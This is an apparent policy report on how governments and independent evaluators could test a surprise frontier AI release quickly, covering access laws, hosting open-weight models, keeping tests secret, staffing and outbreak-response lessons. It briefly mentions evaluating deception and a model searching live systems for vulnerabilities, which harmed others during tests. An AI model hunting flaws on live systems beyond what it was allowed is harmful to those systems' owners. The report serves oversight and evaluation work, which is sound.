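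The order has two large gaps as preparation for a surprise release. Its threshold covers only cyber ability, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify. The process also depends on the developer telling the government about a model while it is still under development. A company that launches without warning will not have done this, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

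Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden find no penalty for refusing, but they warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that refuse might lose ground in competing for government contracts or becoming trusted partners. These incentives to take part are strong for a large US company and probably weak for a Chinese one.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank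 is a critic of the administration, but the sequence supports its argument, because OpenAI is unlikely to have ignored what had just happened to its rival.

The GPT-5.6 case also suggests that government review can be quick, since only twelve days passed between the preview and the reported approval. But export controls let a government stop distribution; they don't ensure a good test. A developer could withdraw its model and still not give evaluators any documents, access to the model's reasoning or a version without safeguards. Once the weights are on the internet, shutting down the developer's service no longer stops distribution.

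### An unpublished framework and a dispute over who tests first

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

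That was still the case on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgements. Regardless of his view of the administration, evaluators outside the US government cannot plan around rules they cannot read.

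Sharing models with other governments had already become a problem in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

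There is a reasonable case for testing at home first, because a short head start gives defenders time to fix any serious flaws the model can find in American infrastructure. But the request held up UK AISI, which has a strong public record. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited UK AISI with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this does not prove that it found less. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, which could allow them to work at the same time.

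On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that US developers could again give UK AISI early access (relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The reversal allows developers to share models but gives UK AISI no right to receive them. Since one office interrupted access with a request, a plan that relies on a single government institute looks fragile.

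### Laws and pledges

The EU has the strongest legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can act when the information a developer has provided is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

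A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start imposing these fines. The fines can apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so Article 92 is the only arrangement here with real force against an uncooperative developer abroad. Levi and colleagues more generally contrast binding European rules, which carry significant penalties, with a comparatively light American approach.

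Article 92 would probably still be too slow for the first week. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives, then send a request that gives its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. The deadline could be short, but a company that wanted to resist could miss it and contest the fine later. The AI Office could save time by drafting requests and appointing experts beforehand, but even then Article 92 seems more useful for obtaining a full assessment in the second month than an early result.

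Illinois's SB 315 is also binding. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. But a company could meet both requirements without letting anyone test a new model on release day. The law might help indirectly if the auditor already had a contract, security clearance and contacts that made an emergency test easier to arrange.

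The commitments in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 do not give evaluators access to a new model within days. They are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). This adds Meta and Nvidia to the companies that have made some commitment to the US government. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, is not among the signatories.

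Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as "morally binding", with room for later federal legislation. A moral obligation might influence the six companies that signed, since they care about their standing in Washington, but it cannot bind a company that didn't sign.

### Running an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes the weights, evaluators no longer need any of this permission. They still need enough computing hardware to run the model, and the largest open-weight models require a lot of it.

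The main constraint is memory. A model's weights take one byte per parameter at 8-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 AI chips. The table shows the minimum number of H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, needed to hold the weights.

| Model | Precision | Memory for the weights | H200 chips | Servers of eight chips |
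|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4-bit | 800 GB | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8-bit | 1,600 GB | 12 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 8-bit | 2,800 GB | 20 | 3 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and a long cyber attack produces a lot of text. Evaluators who want to run many attempts at once may need several times as many chips. They could compress the weights below the precision the developer published, but this can weaken the model and hide the dangerous abilities they are looking for.

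Most institutes could afford to rent the servers. CAISI has not published how many chips it used or what it paid, but if an H200 costs $4 an hour, two servers would cost about $10,800 for a week and three about $16,100. Finding three free servers on the day might be harder than paying for them, so evaluators would do better to reserve them in advance. Downloading the 2.8 terabytes of weights would take under 40 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

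Evaluators then need to configure the model. For V4 Pro, CAISI followed the developer's recommendations for maximum input length, maximum answer length and randomness in word choice. It also used the recommended standing instructions, set thinking to the maximum and made sure the model kept its earlier reasoning as it worked. If a model has a new design, the software that runs it may also need an update before the model works properly.

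CAISI checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That test has 198 questions, so if a model gets 90% right and answers each question once, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. The check will reveal a badly broken installation but can easily miss a small fault. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the installation is faulty, because the developer's published score may be too high.

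Evaluators could resolve some of this by sending the same public questions to the developer's paid service and to their own copy of the model. If the service scores much higher, their installation is probably faulty. If the two scores match each other but not the published figure, evaluators should be more suspicious of the published figure.

### What each run costs

Buying access by the token is often cheaper than hosting the model. CAISI listed DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro as $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 per million for input the service has stored from an earlier step, and $3.48 per million for output. The discount for stored input matters for agents because they resend their work history at every step.

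A cyber range attempt that uses 100 million tokens would cost about $12 if 95 million were stored input, 4 million were new input and 1 million were output. If the service stored nothing, the same attempt would cost about $176. UK AISI's actual long runs fall between the two, at roughly $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6.

Teams host a model themselves so that they can see exactly what they are running, remove its safeguards, train it further and keep their tests private. Price is a weak reason to do so. Two servers cost $10,800 for a week, which would buy about 900 attempts from DeepSeek at $12 each, and most teams won't run that many in the first week.

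Prices per token are also a poor guide to the cost of running a benchmark, because some models use many more tokens than others. V4 Pro charges over twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input and somewhat less for output. When CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both models solved on seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Evaluators should base their budget on a small trial run.

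### Keeping secret tests secret

Anyone who tests a model through its developer's service shows the developer the questions. The company can store them and use them to train its next model, and the benchmark would then no longer be held out. The company might also learn which attacks a government is most worried about. In cybersecurity, tests built on unpublished vulnerabilities can be costly to replace.

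The damage is mostly to later evaluations. A developer probably can't retrain a large model in the few days the test takes, although it could change a filter or block an account. The current model's score is therefore still useful, and in an emergency it may be worth sacrificing some private tests to get it.

Evaluators can ask a cooperative developer to promise not to keep or use the questions. Some researchers hope to replace trust with technology such as secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where neither side can see the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before developers and evaluators can rely on them at scale, so they are a doubtful choice for an emergency.

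If the developer is unfamiliar or hostile, evaluators should assume that it will keep everything they send. They can prepare two sets of tests. The first would contain public tasks and private ones they are willing to expose, and they could run it through the developer's service on the first day. They would keep the second on their own machines until the weights were available, which took eleven days for K3. If a model stays closed, the second set might never be safe to use.

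Once the weights are out, evaluators can use the model through an independent hosting company. This saves them from finding chips and keeps their questions from the developer. However, the hosting company can see the questions, and it may add its own filter or run the model with the wrong settings. This option is sensible for less sensitive tests in the first day or two, while the evaluators' own servers are starting up.

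## Who would do the work, and how could more people be called in?

Once evaluators have access to a model, they need enough skilled people to use it. A standing team could handle one or two of the six questions in the first week. To answer more, it would have to share the work with other organisations or bring in outside experts, but the usual ways of hiring take months.

### Who can test what

The table lists organisations with relevant experience for the first five questions. Answering the sixth, what an attacker gains, depends on comparing their results with those of older models.

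| Question | Government bodies | Non-profits, companies and research centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | UK AISI, CAISI, the NSA for classified tests | Irregular, MITRE |
| Biological and chemical weapons | UK AISI, CAISI, US National Laboratories | SecureBio |
| Work without supervision | UK AISI | METR |
| Safeguards | UK AISI, CAISI | SecureBio, for biology |
| Deception | UK AISI | Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research |

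Irregular is a security company that tests models' hacking ability. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. UK AISI appears in every row, so one institute would probably do much of the work after a surprise release.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, plus £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

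CAISI is far smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025 and receives $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, including $16 million for an expansion that includes rapid testing of frontier systems. The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. This estimate seems plausible because it is close to what the UK already spends.

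CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In the autumn CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's role as leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

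### Skills that few people have

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of how to bring in more people. A joint project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, it draws on interviews with current and former US officials and outside experts about who could help in an AI-related national security crisis. An earlier paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), examines more broadly whether the government could detect and respond to such threats. In one of its scenarios, which is close to a surprise release, users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

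The interviewees said people with deep expertise in both AI and a second field, such as cybersecurity or biology, were very rare. They are valuable partly because they can translate between specialists. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer who have never worked together usually need longer than a crisis lasts to learn each other's technical language. One interviewee said US cyber agencies were especially short of people who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

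A rapid evaluation needs several kinds of specialist at once. Someone has to judge whether the model's laboratory advice would work, and someone else whether a failed attack reflects the model's limits or a broken tool. SecureBio's open-ended testing of GPT-5.5 depended on only three specialists. An open-weight model also requires engineers who can run it across several servers and, for a worst-case estimate, train it further.

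Competition for these people may get worse. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators. Regular audits would eventually fund more jobs and training, but at first they would occupy the people governments might want in an emergency.

### Would a large permanent team cost too much?

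O'Brien and colleagues argue that the US government cannot keep hundreds of AI security specialists on permanent staff at salaries that compete with industry. Leading researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay is capped at six. They also argue that people who keep working in industry or research will know the latest systems better than those who left a few years ago, and that a temporary force can change as the threats change.

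The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Three hundred of them would cost $105 million, more than ten times CAISI's annual appropriation. Matching industry pay could cost several times as much.

Whether $105 million is too much is largely a political choice. The Institute for Progress compares its proposed $84 million budget to the price of roughly one F-35 fighter jet, and the UK already pays for a team of more than 100. The pay ceiling is a stronger objection, because a larger budget would not remove it. The case for temporary staff is also weaker in evaluation than in most crisis work. Newcomers can run tests and read transcripts in the first week, but someone must already have built the tests and learned how they fail. A government that relied mainly on outsiders would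 have too few people to direct them.

### Why hiring takes months

Three US hiring routes avoid the normal competition for federal jobs, but the study finds that even these routinely take three to six months.

| Route | Who can join | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3 to 6 months, up to a year | Excludes staff of for-profit companies |
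| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone suitably qualified | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can slow it | Cannot do the work of the agency's regular staff |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, often anyone | Typically weeks or months | Urgent-need appointments last at most 60 days in a year |

In an IPA assignment, an organisation lends a member of its staff to an agency. The two negotiate who pays, and lawyers on both sides review the agreement. The agency must also certify a new lender as a non-profit, which it can do only once a particular person is going through the process. The newcomer then needs a badge, a computer and access to files, which normally takes a few more weeks. Hiring teams are often short-staffed and may not know enough about AI to judge the candidates.

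The consultant route fits CAISI badly because its regular staff already evaluate models, so an outside expert could advise them but might not be allowed to do the evaluations. The urgent-need category of Schedule A seems a better fit, because it permits work that regular staff already do and 60 days is ample for a rapid assessment. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. But an appointment that took two weeks would have come too late for UK AISI and CAISI's testing of Kimi K3.

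### Security clearances and conflicts of interest

A Secret clearance typically takes several months to obtain. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency over $5,000. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

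Only US citizens can obtain these clearances. This excludes much of the field, since most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Past drug use can also disqualify people or deter them from applying, and agencies apply the rules differently. Someone who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it.

These delays matter less for a rapid evaluation than for the crises the study covered, such as sabotage of an electricity grid. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 scores, and one of the two tests was a public benchmark. People without security clearances could do much of that work, leaving cleared staff to run classified cyber tests and compare the results with intelligence. A government that required clearances for everyone would therefore lose a lot of help for little benefit.

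Conflict-of-interest rules are the larger obstacle for company staff. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that directly and predictably affects their own finances or those of an outside employer. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares or rights to future shares, and people are unlikely to sell their shares for two weeks of government work. An engineer at a frontier company could not judge that company's model, and testing a rival's might be just as difficult, because a damaging report on one company can help its competitors.

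The government can ease some of these restrictions by classifying a recruit as a special government employee, someone expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year. The recruit can then keep an outside salary while working for the government. The criminal rule on financial interests still applies, and so does a permanent ban on later representing anyone before the government in the same specific matter.

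Personal conflict-of-interest rules generally don't cover contractors, although agencies must still check for conflicts at the contracting company. But a legal arrangement may still not produce a credible result. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators should not currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Company staff could more safely help with tasks such as getting an unfamiliar model to run, while people who own no shares in the industry judge what it can do.

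### How to have experts ready

O’Brien and colleagues recommend doing most of the hiring, clearance and ethics work before a crisis. Their main proposals would work as follows.

| Proposal | Work done beforehand | What happens in an emergency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills inventory | Agencies record their staff's AI skills and clearances | Managers find and borrow people already in government | Adds no new experts |
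| Reserve corps | A central office recruits, clears and trains outside experts | Agencies ask the office to call up reservists | Employers may not release them |
| "Zero-hour" contracts | Agencies put cleared experts on retainer | Experts start work and bill for their hours | Agency staff must supervise them |
| New hiring power | Congress or the federal personnel office creates a dedicated route | Agencies appoint experts directly | Does not itself fund or clear anyone |

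The easiest first step is to list the people who could do the work. Interviewees said the government had no comprehensive database of cleared AI security professionals, and in 2023 federal auditors found the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. For a rapid evaluation, the list should also show who has used the test software recently, since it's hard to tell from a general label such as "AI expert" who could start tomorrow.

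The National AI Reserve Corps is the most ambitious proposal. Its members would keep their normal jobs until an agency needed them, then serve as special government employees with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would train with the agencies, perhaps twice a year, so that everybody knew who was in charge. The White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST have all been suggested as hosts, and all have drawbacks. Researchers at frontier companies who were consulted for the study said they would be less willing to join a Homeland Security programme. NIST has the most relevant expertise but few resources to run a corps.

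A reserve would be much cheaper than a permanent force. A hundred reservists paid at the top of the ordinary pay scale, about $195,200 a year, would earn roughly $750,000 in total for ten working days. Top Secret clearances for all of them would cost at least another $500,000. A permanent team of 100 would cost about $35 million a year. The reserve figure covers only two weeks of work and excludes the central office and the exercises.

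Under a zero-hour contract, the agency agrees pay and conditions with an expert beforehand, then clears them and issues a badge. It can also hire the expert as an occasional federal employee on similar terms. FEMA, the US disaster agency, already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters. Another kind of advance contract lets several companies compete for each job as it arises, but interviewees expected those orders to take weeks, or up to two months. Individual retainers are therefore more suitable for the first week.

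The study's first choice is a new hiring power from Congress, because Congress can also relax the limits on pay. Such provisions are often only a sentence or two long. The federal personnel office could probably create a new Schedule A hiring category sooner. Another option is to open IPA staff loans to for-profit companies, as Congress has already done for the Defense Department through a separate exchange programme. This could give companies influence over the officials who regulate them, so the study suggests time limits and a ban on policy work.

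All these plans depend on employers lending staff when their skills are most in demand. The lending employer can end an IPA assignment at any time, and a frontier company may want to keep its security staff if a rival's model has just made attacks easier. Moving experts also doesn't create more of them, so if CAISI called up half of METR's staff in the first week, the public would lose much of an independent assessment. A reserve would do more good if it recruited people who don't already test models at launch, such as university researchers, national laboratory scientists and specialists from other industries.

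The need for supervision also limits how many people can be called in. Contractors may test and advise, but government employees must have enough expertise to check their work and make the decisions. A team of about 20 could not properly supervise 100 newcomers, so a larger reserve also requires a larger CAISI.

In the meantime, CAISI has smaller options. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to apply for federal jobs or guest researcher arrangements. The Institute for Progress suggests borrowing staff from other agencies or having those agencies pay CAISI for evaluations, but considers these stopgaps too piecemeal to support even a limited version of CAISI. It also points to a Commerce Department fund that could pay for one-time investments or surge capacity.

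### Federally funded research centres

Some of the people the government needs already work at federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that do long-term work for government sponsors. These include the RAND Corporation's national security centres, MITRE's centres and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Many of their staff have clearances, and their contracts are already in place. O'Brien and colleagues think the centres are probably the easiest outside source of help in the near term, although the centres don't have enough AI specialists to meet the whole need.

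Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed a more permanent role for research centres. The Defense Department would appoint them as third-party assessors, while federal agencies kept the final decision. Suitable centres would include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

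The two proposals complement each other. A reserve corps offers a wide range of skills but has to build a team from people with different employers. A research centre has staff who already work together in secure buildings, but they may know less about the newest models. The proposal for outside assessors would add a step to the government's decision, and it covers models that developers submit voluntarily. To help with a surprise release, the centres would need a standing order to start testing as soon as the model appeared, without a separate request each time.

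### Who pays the evaluators, and who controls them?

Evaluators who charge developers for tests have a reason to avoid upsetting them. Those who refuse fees still need the developer's permission to test before release. Lawrence Chan told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem". Public money could replace the fees and pay for building tests between releases, when no developer is buying an evaluation, but evaluators would still depend on developers to grant access voluntarily.

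Having a public body assign evaluators would help more. Developers could not choose a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would not lose their next contract for reporting unwelcome findings. Under the plan for federally funded research centres, for example, the Defense Department would appoint the assessors. Assignment works best when the developer cannot refuse, or when the weights are public and its consent is not needed.

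One bill would create a non-profit foundation through which industry and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. The Institute for Progress favours the foundation as a flexible source of money. But if frontier developers became large donors, CAISI would start to face the same doubts as private evaluators, so their donations would need strict limits.

Public funding doesn't protect an evaluator from politicians either. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (26 June 2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI still published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any such order must have started later or made exceptions, perhaps for Chinese models. By November, according to ABC News, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

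In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. ABC News later reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the change could bring CAISI more influence and money. Kratsios had told Congress in January that the center could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

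Closer ties to the White House could speed up a response, since senior officials would hear about a dangerous model sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to trust the findings, especially if they never saw the evidence. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make CAISI harder to dismantle. To protect CAISI's independence, it would also need to specify who may stop a report and for what reasons.

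### What it costs to keep tests current

The budget has to cover new tests as well as staff, because public tests leak into training data and new models become too capable for the remaining tests to be useful. Axios reports that Cisco built an internal benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

EquiStamp's Chris Canal quoted $50,000 to $100,000 for one unpublished flaw. At that price, a test the size of ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, would cost $2 million to $4 million before any software development, or 20% to 40% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Using ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, but chance would affect the scores more.

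One frontier company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities. Flaws found by AI may well become a cheaper source of test material, but letting a model hunt for them on live systems could harm other people, as the incidents during UK AISI's tests show. Evaluators could instead have models search copies of software on isolated machines and have experts confirm what the models find.

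The Institute for Progress allows $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running tests. It assumes that evaluations can run for many years before needing major updates, so their builders can move to other work. This looks optimistic for cyber tests, given how quickly models have caught up with them in 2026. A plan for surprise releases should treat test-building as a permanent expense and have the hardest tests ready before they are needed.

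### Can several evaluators share the work?

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is encouraging evidence that separate organisations can work together quickly on a surprise release. The two institutions already had an agreement on research and testing, so they did not have to build a partnership that week. But their assessment covered only one area of risk and involved only two partners.

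Adding institutes may not add testing capacity. Kenya's institute, for example, contributed useful tasks and translations to the 2025 joint exercise but apparently did not run the models. The organiser would need to know before an emergency which partners could run a frontier model and which could help by writing tasks or checking answers in other languages.

Dividing the work by type of risk is probably the simplest arrangement. SecureBio could test biology while METR tested autonomy, each with its own staff and software, so neither would have to wait for the other. Splitting a single benchmark between teams is riskier because small differences in settings can change the scores, which may be why GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed between two government reports. Teams that share a benchmark should first run a few of the same tasks and compare results, and they also need separate connections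 to the model.

Exercises could expose such problems before a real release. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which government, companies and non-profits talk through an imagined incident. These can show whether people know whom to call and who makes decisions, but not whether the test software works or whether two teams get the same score. To check that, evaluators could treat an ordinary open-weight release as a surprise, starting with no special preparation and comparing their results after five days.

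## What can be learned from outbreak response teams?

Public health agencies have decades of experience with emergencies that arrive without warning. They keep lists of experts to call on, use a fixed set of questions to judge an outbreak before they have many facts, measure how quickly they respond, and prepare research protocols in advance. Each method could help after a surprise AI release, though each has sometimes failed.

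An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) tested much of this system in 2026. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May. The World Health Organization (WHO) bulletin *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Bundibugyo is a rarer relative of the best-known Ebola virus, and it had no licensed vaccine or specific treatment.

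### Calling up experts from a network

WHO set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) in 2000 to lend experts to countries in an emergency. By the end of 2024 it had more than 310 partners, including universities, hospitals and public health institutes. A deployment works like this:

1. The affected country and WHO agree what kind of help it needs.
2. WHO sends a request to a contact person at each partner institution, describing the outbreak, the skills required and the likely length of stay.
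3. The contacts look for suitable colleagues and offer them through an online platform.
4. A WHO team in Geneva removes offers that don't meet the requirements, and the country chooses from the rest.
5. WHO gives the experts unpaid contracts that cover travel, insurance and living costs, while their employers keep paying their salaries.

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations between 2000 and 2024. A typical deployment lasts four to eight weeks, according to WHO's *GOARN*. It is harder to say how quickly the experts arrived, because the published figures mostly cover how many went and how long they stayed. Several organisations have to agree to each deployment, so a roster like this may not deliver help within days.

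Many partners are not ready to deploy staff immediately. *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Parry, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 85 partners in Asia and the Pacific, and 47 replied. Only 40% of those said they could deploy staff immediately, and 45% had ever deployed anyone through the network. If none of the partners that did not reply were ready, the share across all 85 would be 22%. Respondents blamed money, contracts, slow internal approval and too few trained staff. Only 38% said they kept paying staff who deployed, although the network relies on employers to do so.

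COVID-19 exposed another weakness when everyone needed the same people at once. GOARN made 24 deployments to the Western Pacific in the first quarter of 2020 but only two in the second, when borders closed. Senior experts were busy at home, and many of the replacements partners offered lacked the required experience. An AI expert reserve could face the same problem.

AI evaluators have one big advantage over outbreak responders because they can test a model from anywhere, without a flight or a visa. Two-thirds of the partners that Parry and colleagues surveyed were interested in remote deployment, and some suggested pairing newcomers with experienced responders. Evaluators could easily apply both ideas to reading transcripts or checking a model's laboratory advice.

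The alternative to a roster is a permanent team, but one takes a long time to build. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, Britain created a Public Health Rapid Support Team that combined government staff and academics. *An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research* (Raftery, Hossain and Palmer, 2021) reports that the team took a year and a half to establish and three years to become fully operational. The Zika emergency began in the meantime. The team had strong political support, so the delay seems to have been caused more by bureaucracy than by opposition.

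A response team that exists officially may still be unable to respond quickly. An evaluation in 2016 found working rapid response teams in 31% of the Congolese provinces it assessed and about 10% of the health zones. North Kivu later had plenty of teams, but they struggled to answer alerts within 24 hours because they lacked money and transport, according to *Assessment of the integrated disease surveillance and response system implementation*. North Kivu is now one of two provinces that account for most of the new Ebola cases.

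### Judging an event before the facts are in

The International Health Regulations are the treaty that governs how countries report health threats. Annex 2 asks a government four questions about an unusual event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

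The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If it answers yes to any two questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, whatever the answers.

All of the questions can be answered without a diagnosis. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the Congolese mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026)). These facts were enough to answer yes to the first two questions, ten days before a laboratory identified the virus.

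The questions are a response to the late reporting of SARS. The disease began spreading in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. The treaty then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised version covers any serious event, including one of unknown cause, and lets WHO follow up unofficial reports and ask the government for a reply within 24 hours.

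The treaty still has no penalty for a government that reports late, and a country that reports honestly can suffer for it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from the region within days. AI developers may conclude from the export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 that disclosure could hurt them too. A company has a reason not to run a test if disclosing an alarming result could take its product off the market.

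Evaluators could still borrow the basic idea of setting a deadline for deciding whether an event needs attention and accepting rough answers. After a surprise release, they could often tell from the developer's own scores whether the model was unexpectedly strong, and they would know whether anyone could download it. But Annex 2 is backed by a legal duty to report, and no treaty requires AI developers to report a dangerous model.

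In its rapid risk assessments, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) rates the probability of infection in a particular population and the impact if it happens, then combines the two into an overall risk level. Assessors also say how confident they are in the evidence. This matters because "low risk" can mean that good evidence points to little danger, or only that nobody has found much yet.

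ECDC's early assessments of COVID-19 show that a low risk rating can soon prove wrong. On 14 February 2020, ECDC rated the risk to people in the European Union as low. A week later, Italian doctors discovered a large outbreak in Lombardy, and by 2 March the rating was moderate to high. European countries had mainly been testing people with links to China, so the small number of confirmed cases was a poor estimate of the true number. Stating confidence separately from the rating doesn't prevent such errors, but it warns readers that the rating may change.

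It also helps to say who is at risk. In May 2026, WHO (2026) rated the Ebola risk as very high in the DRC, high in the region and low globally. An assessment of Kimi K3 could likewise have rated the risk to small, poorly defended companies separately from the risk to banks. It should have given no rating for biological weapons, because the institutes had published no tests of that risk.

### Seven days, one day and seven days

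Under the 7-1-7 target, health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, then notify the responsible authority within one day. Responders have another seven days to complete seven early actions, which include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting to treat patients. The non-profit Resolve to Save Lives developed the target from records of earlier outbreaks and the incubation periods of common epidemic diseases.

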